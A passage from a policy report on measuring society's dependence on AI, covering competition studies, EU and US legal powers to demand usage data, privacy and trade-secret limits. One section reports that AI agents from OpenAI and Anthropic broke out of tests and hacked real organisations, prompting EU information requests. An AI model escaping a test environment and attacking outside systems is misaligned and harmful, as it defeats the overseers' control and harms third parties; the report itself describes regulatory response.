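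The IPCC offers a more ambitious model. One of its groups writes the methods that countries use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions, so the IPCC shapes what countries measure without measuring anything itself. The AI panel can set up working groups too, and one of them could design a standard test of how well staff work with and without AI. If 30 countries ran the same test every year, the panel could synthesise the results. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, which could assign this one when they review its future in 2027.

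The panel's 40 experts only have to agree broadly on a text, and their task includes recording disagreements, so they could report that some experts see signs of growing dependence while others do not. The need for agreement may still favour well-established findings, and the evidence for a slow loss of skills will probably be among the last to become well established.

Yearly publication is not much of an obstacle either, because dependence builds up over years. Outdated evidence is a bigger problem. The share of US businesses using AI rose by almost half in the year to November 2026, according to official figures, so a figure in an annual report can be far too low by the time the next report is due.

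Access to data is the most serious obstacle. The UN panel writes that even governments' experts mainly receive the test results that AI developers choose to share. The panel has less leverage than governments because it cannot regulate or fine a company. It also could not make a benefits agency test its caseworkers. It would struggle to run a measurement programme itself for decades, because its 40 members serve three-year terms and its budget depends partly on donors.

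The panel would therefore need governments to do the measuring. Countries use the IPCC's methods because a climate treaty requires them to report their emissions, but no treaty requires them to report how many of their hospitals or ministries could still work without AI. The General Assembly could ask for such reports in 2027, but its resolutions generally don't bind member states, so each government would decide whether to run the tests.

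## What do competition authorities' studies of foundation models show, and what do they leave out?

Competition authorities have found that AI developers compete hard with each other but rely on a few large companies for chips, computing and access to customers. Their studies don't cover whether those customers could manage without AI. A competition authority can examine almost any sector, including hospitals and banks, but it asks whether customers have a real choice of provider at a good price and quality. A country could have many AI models to choose from and still be unable to run its public services without AI.

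### Why the authorities looked early

In a market study, an authority examines how a whole market works. It gathers evidence from companies, customers and experts, then publishes its findings without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It may later open a case against a company, propose new rules or do nothing.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. It explained in the launch document, *AI Foundation Models Initial review*, that it did so because a period in which many new products appear can end with a few companies holding most of the market power.

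In both online search and social media, popular services collected more data from their users, improved faster and attracted more users, until newcomers could hardly compete. By the time an authority has proved an offence, the rivals may be gone. An early study takes less work than proving an offence, and it reaches companies while they are still settling on a business model.

The CMA consulted more than 70 stakeholders for its first report, published in September 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK CMA publishes initial report on regulation of AI* (2023). Sidley's *AI Foundation Models* recounts that the CMA found significant competition and innovation and proposed principles for keeping the market open.

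Seven months later it was more worried. "When we started this work, we were curious," the CMA quoted its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, as saying. "Now, we have real concerns." Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* lists the three risks she described:

- companies that control what developers need, such as computing power, could restrict rivals' access to it
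- companies that already dominate a consumer or business market could steer their customers towards particular AI services
- partnerships between the largest companies could strengthen the market power they already have

The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments, which it called an "interconnected web". Pinsent Masons reported that the CMA accepted that some might help competition and said each needed its own assessment.

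### What the American study found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked more closely at three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to supply information, and a year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC noted that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total and that all three develop their own AI models, which means each was funding a competitor.

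In return, the cloud companies received consultation rights, control and exclusivity to varying degrees, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). The developers also had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud services. According to MLex's summary, *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025), such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing resources and skilled engineers. Lina Khan, then FTC chair, also warned of lock-in and of partners learning each other's sensitive information.

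The staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners supported the report only in part. Ferguson (2025) stressed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that AI could drive innovation, economic growth and productivity.

The report is useful to anyone studying correlated reliance because it traces which developers depend on which cloud companies.

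### The same concerns in other countries

In July 2024 the CMA, the FTC, the European Commission and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement on generative AI. They warned that a few firms controlled essential inputs and that established companies could entrench their position, according to JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024).

France's competition authority had published an opinion on generative AI the month before. The authority was concerned about developers' reliance on Nvidia's chips and software, and it suggested that the EU consider regulating cloud services through which customers use AI models. South Korea's authority published a report in December 2024, and Japan's followed in June 2025.

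The Japanese authority also raised the concern that if rival shops let AI set their prices, the prices may rise together without any agreement between the shops. This is close to correlated reliance, but a competition authority worries about it because shoppers would pay too much. It would have less reason to worry if the shops all used AI to order stock and all ran out of milk on the same day.

### Many developers, few suppliers

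By 2026 the market for models looked more competitive than the CMA had feared. In a June policy brief, the OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of language models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a customer can buy at each price. Three years ago two developers had models on this frontier, and now eight do. A model usually stays there for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it.

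Concentration is higher among the developers' suppliers. The same brief cites estimates that in 2023 three companies held 74% of the cloud market and Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. It cautions that high shares do not establish a competition problem, since much depends on how the companies behave. But a company that runs data centres, trains models and sells office software can favour its own products at each stage, even while the price of models falls.

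The OECD's competition committee discussed these suppliers in December 2025. Its background paper, *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), covers the supply of chips and other computing resources and recommends that authorities watch the market closely and combine enforcement with advice to governments.

Nobody has equally good figures for AI providers' own market shares. The OECD calls such data "difficult to obtain", and the agenda for one of its 2026 workshops, *Competition in the AI landscape* (2026), describes measuring competition in AI as a significant challenge. The available numbers count very different things:

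| What the figure counts | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks | 47 | April 2026 |
| Developers with a model on the price and performance frontier | 8 | April 2026 |
| Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | 159.1 million | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Share of the global cloud market held by the three largest companies | 74% | 2023 |
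| Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors | 90% | 2023 |

OpenAI reported the ChatGPT figure to comply with EU law, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). The figure equals about 35% of the EU's population, but it covers only ChatGPT's search function. It excludes someone who uses ChatGPT every day to draft letters but never searches with it.

Even with complete data, which company leads the market could depend on whether share is measured by users, revenue or requests. Suppose one company's free chatbot has 90% of all users. A second company earns 60% of the revenue by selling to hospitals and banks. A third handles 70% of all requests, because hundreds of app makers have built its cheap model into their products. The first company might be the easiest to do without, despite having the most users, if most people use its chatbot for recipes and holiday plans.

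### Which AI services the new digital laws cover

Ordinary competition law punishes companies after they misbehave. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses rely on to reach their customers. The European Commission designates both the gatekeepers and the specific services the rules cover.

When the European Commission reviewed the Digital Markets Act in April 2026, it had designated 23 services from seven companies under the law, including search engines, app stores and social networks but no AI assistant. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the law needs no amendment, but the Commission promises to assess whether some AI services should count as "virtual assistants", a category already in the law. The Commission could also investigate whether AI needs its own category, according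 to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*.

Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation*, reports that by June the Commission was looking at AI assistants from companies including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that large technology companies were giving it user numbers for their assistants. The Commission designated ChatGPT in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, not the DMA.

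The Commission first designated cloud services under the DMA on 8 December 2026, when it named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The two companies have six months to comply. According to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026), they must make it easier for customers to move their data elsewhere and to switch between software services on their clouds, or face fines of up to 10% of global turnover. A further investigation into whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing is still open.

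Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, so the Commission had to argue from their role in the market. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published in June, set out its provisional reasons. Customers appeared to be locked in and to face high costs if they left. The companies' AI tools and partnerships had also become a decisive factor when organisations chose a cloud provider. A town hall might therefore choose a provider for the AI model it offers, then have to move all its records if it wanted to leave.

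Some of the Commission's other cases are more directly about AI. In January 2026 it began proceedings on how Google must open Android to rival AI services and share search data with competitors. It has also used ordinary competition law against Meta, which had barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp.

Under a comparable UK regime, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then impose rules on it. In 2024 the CMA suggested giving priority to office software and mobile systems because people often reach AI through them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*. In October 2025 it designated Google's search business, including the AI-written answers in search results but not Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

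When the Commission announced its provisional view on cloud services, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that Europe was "increasingly reliant" on them. As expected from her office, she concluded that the market has to work well, with equal treatment for all providers. An official responsible for monitoring dependence might instead have asked which organisations could still work if the cloud failed.

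### Five rivals and total dependence

Two hypothetical countries each have 1,000 organisations. In both, five AI providers share the market equally, customers can switch providers in a week, and prices fall by 30% a year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider's market share | 20% | 20% |
| Time needed to change provider | One week | One week |
| Yearly change in price | −30% | −30% |
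| Work that organisations could do without any AI | 80% | 5% |

A competition authority might object to a merger between two of the five providers, but it would have little reason to worry about either market as it stands. Its files on the two countries would look the same because they would not include the information in the last row. If a security flaw forced all five providers to suspend their services, organisations in Country A would lose a fifth of their work and those in Country B would lose nearly all of it.

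The omission is deliberate. The DMA's stated aims are "contestability", meaning that newcomers have a fair chance against established companies, and fairness towards the businesses and people who use those companies' services. A briefing on AI, competition and regulation by the economics consultancy Oxera (2025) mentions effects on society only where they bear on competition. This focus is reasonable, because no company has done anything wrong in Country B, and a competition authority would exceed its powers if it told hospitals to employ more staff than they wanted.

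Healthy competition may even speed up the move from Country A to Country B. The OECD attributes faster adoption and more intensive use to better models and lower prices, and counts this as a gain because it expects higher productivity. In a record of dependence, the same change would appear as more delegation.

Competition among the customers has a similar effect. Two accounting firms might each have €10 million in revenue and €500,000 in profit. If the first spends €300,000 to keep four people who can do the work without AI, its profit falls to €200,000, and its clients notice no difference until the AI stops. If the second uses its extra profit to cut prices, the first may have to let the four people go.

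How often this happens will vary. The OECD's companion paper on the companies that use AI, *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025), finds that AI's effects on competition depend heavily on the sector, the firm's size and its access to data and other inputs. A private clinic with loyal patients can afford spare staff more easily than a haulier bidding for every contract.

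### Different companies, same mistakes

Five providers also offer less protection against wrong answers than you would expect from their number. Suppose five employers each use a different company's model to screen job applications, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of suitable candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given suitable candidate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

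Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on the same people, perhaps because all five models undervalue foreign qualifications. Each model still rejects 10% of suitable candidates, so no employer sees any change. But all five models now reject the same 5%, so about 5,000 of every 100,000 suitable candidates get no interview, compared with one before.

Experiments by Kim, Garg and colleagues, including on CV screening, suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. Rivalry might make models' errors more alike if developers adopt each other's best methods and compete for the same benchmark scores, though this is conjecture. Either way, a study of market shares would count five independent choices even though the rejected candidates in effect had only one.

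### What easier switching does achieve

Competition policy reduces part of society's dependence on AI. An organisation that can change provider in two days is much less exposed to a price rise, a bankruptcy or a foreign government's order than one that needs months.

Suppose a hospital faces a 2% chance each year that its AI provider becomes permanently unavailable, and that moving to another takes 30 days. Its expected loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 days a year. It also faces a 0.1% chance each year that it can no longer use any provider, in which case it would need 250 days to rebuild its old way of working. That adds 0.001 × 250 = 0.25 days, for a total of 0.85 days a year.

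If new rules on data and compatibility cut the time needed to change provider to two days, the first figure falls to 0.04 and the total to 0.29. This removes about two-thirds of the expected loss, which few other policies could do so quickly. Most of the remaining loss comes from the rarer case, which no rule on switching can affect.

The calculation assumes that the other providers have room for new customers. Switching may also become harder as organisations build AI agents into their computer systems. The OECD expects that security concerns could raise the cost of changing provider and favour large companies that sell AI and cybersecurity together.

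The OECD credits open development with reducing dependence on a small number of providers. An organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer goes out of business, but it still needs chips, electricity and people who can run the model.

### Where competition law comes closest

One standard tool of competition economics does indirectly test whether customers could go back to doing the work themselves. Before an authority can say that a company dominates a market, it has to decide what belongs to that market. Economists imagine that one company is the only seller of a product and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by 5% or 10%. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to something else, that alternative belongs to the same market.

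Suppose an imaginary monopolist charges 1,000 organisations €100 a month each for AI that drafts contracts, and serving each one costs €40. Its monthly profit is 1,000 × €60 = €60,000. Raising the price to €110 would increase the profit per customer to €70. But if 300 organisations respond by giving the work back to their own lawyers, total profit falls to 700 × €70 = €49,000. The increase is unprofitable because human lawyers still compete with the AI.

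A few years later, most of the organisations have no one left who drafts contracts, and only 20 could go back to having people do it. The same price increase now brings in 980 × €70 = €68,600. AI has become a market of its own because people are no longer a substitute for it. If an authority repeated the test every few years and published the results, it would have a rough indicator of dependence, expressed in prices.

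The indicator would have flaws. The test can overstate dependence, because a law firm might pay an extra €10 to avoid inconvenience even if it could manage perfectly well without the AI. It also covers one product at a time, and authorities usually run it only when a merger or a case requires it. Market studies are no more regular. The timetable on the page for the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) review ends on 16 April 2024, when a technical update was published.

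## Who can compel AI companies and their customers to hand over usage data?

No authority can compel AI companies and their customers to hand over all the data needed to monitor dependence on AI. The European Commission has the strongest powers over companies that develop AI models, and it began using them in August 2026. Statistical offices can require ordinary businesses to answer questions, but they have mostly asked whether businesses use AI, not whether they could stop using it. Other authorities can demand parts of the data for their own purposes.

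A monitor would need four kinds of information, which different companies hold:

| What the monitor needs | Example from one hospital | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses which model | The hospital's letter-writing product runs on model A | The product's developer and the model's host |
| For which tasks | It drafts 900 discharge letters a week | The product's developer and the hospital |
| How much people review | Doctors correct 40 of the letters and sign the rest unchanged | Mainly the hospital |
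| What the fallback is | The remaining secretaries could write 150 letters a week | Only the hospital |

An authority that could question only AI companies would learn about the 900 letters but not about the secretaries. The main legal powers differ in whom they reach and in what happens to anyone who refuses:

| Power | Who has to answer | Purpose | Maximum penalty for not answering | Used on AI? |
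|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Checking compliance and investigating systemic risks | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Checking compliance with that Act | 1% of yearly turnover | Yes, since 2024 |
| Section 6(b) of the US FTC Act | Most US businesses, but not banks | Studying business practices | Daily fines | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 |
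| EU and UK competition law | Businesses with relevant evidence | Protecting competition | 1% of yearly turnover, plus daily fines | Yes |
| Statistics law | Businesses in almost every sector | Official statistics | Small fines, such as £2,500 in the UK | Yes, in the US in 2018 |
| Subpoena by the US Office of Financial Research | Financial companies | Financial stability | Enforcement by a court | No known case |

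### What the Commission can ask model providers

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only approach AI companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but it can now compel them to provide information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the documents that a provider has to keep under the AI Act, and any other information it needs to check that the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its purpose. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own tasks.

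The Commission could probably use this power to ask how many hospitals use a model. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess that risk across the EU, and officials can hardly judge the assessment without knowing who the users are. The Commission would find it harder to justify asking for customers' staffing plans, which the provider doesn't have.

A separate power covers access to the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Detailed rules took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the computers that host it. It can also make the provider switch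 off any logging that would let the provider watch the Commission's tests.

Those tests can show how a model handles a forged invoice, but not how many town halls use it to process invoices. The computers that host a model may well hold records of its use. But officials' access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, so they could not simply copy the records to start a database on dependence.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million. The fines also apply to a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers. A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

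### The first requests and investigations

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of the questions seem to have been about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the way models are used after release.

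That last question comes closest to usage data, but it is about how a company monitors its users, presumably to catch misuse. A company could answer it fully without saying how many of those users are courts or hospitals. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company can be fined if it ignores that one too.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing'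 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. As adopted, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The companies can argue that the agents were in a laboratory test, while the Commission can point out that the agents hacked real organisations. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

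The outcome matters less for most data on dependence, because customers use models after release. It could matter a great deal for data on an AI developer's reliance on its own unreleased models to write code and run experiments.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They must now read the replies to the safety questions and prepare two possible investigations, so a regular survey of who relies on which model would probably have to wait.

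### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission has designated one chatbot, ChatGPT, under the Digital Services Act. It classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission had already used the Act in March 2024 to send questions about generative AI to eight large platforms and search engines. Two months later it threatened Microsoft with a fine for leaving out information about Bing's AI features.

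Unlike the other laws here, the Act also gives outside researchers access to data. Companies must provide unpublished data to researchers whom national regulators have vetted. Researchers at non-profit organisations can also claim access to data that is publicly available on the service, without that vetting. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes as a precedent that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

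A vetted researcher's project has to help people understand systemic risks, in the Digital Services Act's sense, or judge what the company does about them. Those risks include harm to public health, so a researcher could probably ask for data on whether people rely on ChatGPT for medical advice. A study of how many law firms have stopped training junior lawyers would be hard to connect to any of the Act's systemic risks. OpenAI could also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

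It is also unclear whether the duties cover more than ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if the Commission accepts this, the data would not include users of a hospital product that another company builds on an OpenAI model, because that product is not part of ChatGPT.

### Orders from competition authorities

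Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. This power therefore suits research better than most investigative powers do. The FTC used it in 2024 to study AI partnerships. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers.

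In principle, the FTC could send similar orders to companies that use AI, for example to ask an airline how many of its staff can still rebook passengers without AI. But the FTC Act does not cover banks or government agencies, and it mostly leaves out non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals. Sending the same questions to ten or more companies also requires approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. This is one reason such studies tend to cover fewer than ten companies, whereas a monitor would need answers from thousands.

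The European Commission can inquire into a whole sector or question individual companies, and it can fine those that don't answer a formal decision. In January 2024 it asked several large technology companies about their agreements with AI developers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can compel evidence in market studies, merger reviews and its newer work on digital markets. Its first review of foundation models relied on companies' cooperation, but it later examined several AI partnerships under its merger powers.

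Competition authorities question customers as well as suppliers, because they need to know whether a customer could switch. An official asking a hospital how long it would take to change AI provider could also ask how long it would take to go back to using secretaries. The hospital might object that the second question has nothing to do with competition, unless the authority has to decide whether human work still competes with AI.

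### What businesses have to tell statisticians

Statistical offices have the widest legal reach over AI companies' customers. Many countries make it an offence for businesses in any industry to ignore certain official surveys. In 2018, the US Census Bureau asked about AI in its compulsory Annual Business Survey, which it sent to about 850,000 firms.

The surveys that track AI most closely are voluntary, including the one the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. That helps explain why only around 10% of businesses answered the Bureau's detailed AI questions last winter. If businesses that depend heavily on AI are less willing to answer, or no longer employ anyone who can, the survey will underestimate dependence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 businesses could not work without AI, and 5% of them reply, compared with 12% of the other 800. The Bureau would receive 10 replies from dependent businesses and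 96 from the rest, and would estimate that about 9% of businesses are dependent when the true share is 20%.

A compulsory survey could also ask about fallbacks, such as how many of a business's staff had done the work by hand in the past year. The legal power largely exists, but statistical offices have not decided to use it for these questions. They are reluctant to add questions because each one takes up businesses' time.

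Fines for ignoring a compulsory statistical survey are much smaller than those for AI developers. A business can be fined up to £2,500 in the UK, and the basic fine in US census law is $500. These sums are trivial to a large bank, but most businesses do answer when the law requires it. Careless answers are a greater risk than refusals, because a statistics office can check a wage bill against tax records but has no way to check a business's guess about how it would manage without AI.

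Statistical offices can also ask for data that companies already have. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the national statistical office require it from larger businesses. A 2024 amendment to the EU's rules on European statistics lets Eurostat and national offices request privately held data that they strictly need for official statistics. They could try to use this power to find out how many requests hospitals, banks and ministries send to each model, without seeing the text of any request. But reliance on AI would first have to become part of Europe's official statistics. Eurostat's AI adoption figures still come from surveys.

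The US Office of Financial Research has a stronger tool, the subpoena, which a court can enforce. The office is part of the Treasury and was set up after the 2008 crisis to give regulators the data they had lacked. Its director can issue a subpoena after finding in writing that the office needs the data and consulting the company's main regulator. The office could therefore make a bank disclose which loan decisions it leaves to AI. It can subpoena only financial companies, so it could not demand data from the AI developer that supplies the bank, and it does not appear to have used this power to study AI.

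### Laws on reporting job losses

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which the Senate referred to committee. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The department would publish the totals.

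The data on unfilled vacancies would be the most useful part of this bill for a monitor, because an organisation can lose its future experts without dismissing anyone. The bill would not measure dependence directly. For example, a company that cut 50 jobs but kept trained staff in reserve would report a larger effect than one that cut five and kept nobody who knew how to do the work.

New York State already has a more modest requirement. Employers there must give the state advance notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the notice form has included a checkbox for whether automation is one of the reasons. In the first months, no employer checked it. AI may have caused none of those layoffs. But blaming AI can bring bad publicity, and because companies seldom cut jobs for a single reason, an employer can leave the box empty without clearly lying. A federal law would have the same problem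 unless it defined when a job loss counts as "because of" AI.

### One purpose at a time

Most of these powers come with limits on how the authority can use the answers. In EU competition cases, for example, the Commission may use the information it obtains only for the purpose of the request. An official investigating whether a cloud company shuts out its rivals could not pass the company's list of hospital customers to a colleague who studies dependence on AI.

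Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the original purpose. This protects companies from excessive data collection, but it seriously hinders anyone trying to measure change over many years. If the Commission collected figures on hospital customers in 2027 to check five providers' risk assessments, and finished the check in 2028, it would have to delete the figures, so nobody could use them in 2032 to see how far reliance had grown. The Commission could perhaps keep totals that no longer identified any company, but the Act doesn't say so.

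A July 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that Article 78 favours companies over regulators. It points out that the Act never defines "strictly necessary", and claims that a company can often block access just by calling information confidential. The first point is fair, but the second now looks too pessimistic, at least for formal proceedings. Under rules that took effect in August 2026, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a version that can be disclosed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

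Statistics laws have a similar limit for a different reason. Statisticians generally may not hand an individual company's answers to a regulator, because businesses answer more honestly if they know their answers can't be used against them. If a hospital admitted in a survey that it had no fallback, the health ministry would see that answer only as part of a total.

Keeping the data apart can make even accurate figures nearly useless. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals. One authority learns from AI companies that 600 of them use model A, and another learns from a survey that 500 have no fallback. The number that both use model A and have no fallback could be anywhere between two extremes:

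smallest possible overlap = 600 + 500 − 1,000 = 100

largest possible overlap = 500

If model A failed, either 100 hospitals would be in serious trouble or 500 would. To find out which, someone would have to match the two lists hospital by hospital. A statistical office is best placed to do this, because many countries let it collect records from other authorities as long as it releases only statistics. It is doubtful, though, that it could obtain records the Commission had gathered under the AI Act, since the Commission has a duty to delete them.

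### Providers answer, customers mostly don't

The second recurring limit is that the laws with the largest fines apply to AI companies, while their customers hold the information about human review and fallback. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not apply to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system at work. Deployers of high-risk systems have some duties, such as keeping logs and cooperating with national authorities, but these duties concern the particular system and are not a means of collecting national figures.

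Once the Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, public authorities will have to register in an EU database the high-risk systems they use. A monitor could then count how many agencies use AI to decide on benefits. The database would not list private companies that use the same kind of system, or record how many caseworkers an agency has left. It would probably also omit a general-purpose assistant that drafts a minister's letters.

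It makes sense to question AI companies first, because they keep exact records and a few dozen of them can describe the use of millions of customers, at far less cost than a survey of those customers. But they can't report customers' fallbacks that they have never seen. Banks in the EU, unlike most customers, must keep registers of their technology suppliers and plan for losing the important ones. In most other sectors, the power to run a compulsory survey is the only existing power that reaches the people who know about these fallbacks.

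### Connecting usage with harm

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should collect usage data together with data on incidents (failures and near misses) and on wider effects on people and the economy. They call this interconnected post-deployment monitoring because it links outcomes after a model's release to their causes and possible remedies.

Incident counts can mislead without usage data. Suppose hospitals report 12 serious AI errors in a year from 6 million requests, and courts report three from 300,000. Hospitals had four times as many errors, but the courts' error rate was five times higher, at ten per million requests compared with two.

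Data on the effects of errors can again change which institution seems to need help most. If hospital staff correct each error in half a day, the 12 errors take 6 days to correct. If the courts have no clerks who can redo the work and need three weeks to correct each error, their three errors take 63 days. A government that knew only the number of errors would send help to the hospitals, although the courts have the more dangerous combination of frequent errors and a poor fallback.

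Stein and colleagues base their case on other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration connects doctors' reports about individual patients with data on a drug's effects across the population, and can then add a warning to the label or take the drug off the market. They note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard response. Their paper does not test this idea on AI. A response may be harder to choose there, because a regulator can withdraw a drug when patients have an alternative but cannot restore the experienced staff of an office that has come to depend on AI.

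They would start by asking companies for a few figures and improve the questions over time. Voluntary cooperation is quick and flexible, and they point out that Britain's statistical office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. But a government that relies on voluntary reporting will get most of its data from the companies most willing to share it. They therefore also support compulsory reporting, especially of information that matters for safety. However, a company that has to publish how often it catches people misusing its model has a reason to look less hard for misuse.

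### What a company shows voluntarily

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn when a company shares data voluntarily. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

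Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, and it might persuade a public authority too. But the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's conclusion or tell whether another expert would have drawn the same one from the same evidence.

The assessment still showed that voluntary access can be useful. METR saw data that no regulator is known to have demanded, and it was free to criticise Anthropic, saying that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration. But the company decides whether to allow another assessment. A monitor of dependence needs the same figures every year, including from companies whose figures are bad, and those companies are the most likely to stop sharing them.

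METR was also studying a form of dependence, since a laboratory that does its research with AI relies on it heavily. But the evidence concerned Anthropic's own work, not that of its customers.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A company can sort requests automatically by industry and task and hand over only the counts, so nobody outside the company has to see what a patient told a chatbot. The strong privacy objection to a government archive of chat logs therefore applies much less to these totals. Small organisations still require some care, because if a town hall employs only one caseworker, publishing a test score for "its caseworkers" reveals that person's result.

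Trade secrecy is harder to overcome, because even a total can reveal one company's figure. Suppose three AI companies handle 9 million, 600,000 and 400,000 requests a month from a country's power stations, and a statistical office publishes only the total, 10 million. The company with 600,000 can subtract its own requests to get its rivals' combined 9.4 million, and so estimate the leader's figure to within about 4%.

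Statisticians have rules to prevent this. Under one common rule, with the margin set at 10%, an office withholds a total if the figures for all but the two largest companies add up to less than 10% of the largest company's figure. Here those figures add up to 400,000, and 10% of the largest is 900,000, so the office would withhold the total. If the three companies had equal shares, it could publish the total.

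The rule therefore keeps the figure from being published when power stations rely almost entirely on one company, which is the case that should worry a monitor most. An office could instead publish a total for all energy and water companies, but that would make the power stations' dependence harder to see. It could also wait until the figure is too old to be of use to a rival, but then the public would learn of the danger late.

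Lawmakers can also require companies to publish figures they might otherwise keep secret. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms and search engines publish their number of users in the EU at least every six months, even though that number would also interest rivals. A similar duty for AI companies could cover the share of requests from hospitals, power companies or courts. The largest provider would have to reveal a little about its market, but every hospital that uses it would learn how many others would need a replacement at the same time if the service became unavailable.

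## What do AI observatories do, and what have new proposals asked for?

AI observatories collect and publish evidence about AI but do not regulate it. The main ones count policies, incidents, investments and users, but none regularly measures how well people and institutions could manage without AI. Since 2023, researchers and advisers have proposed a global register of important AI systems, continuous monitoring and faster figures on jobs. Any of these could make dependence easier to measure, but none of the proposals explicitly includes measuring it.

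### What existing observatories collect

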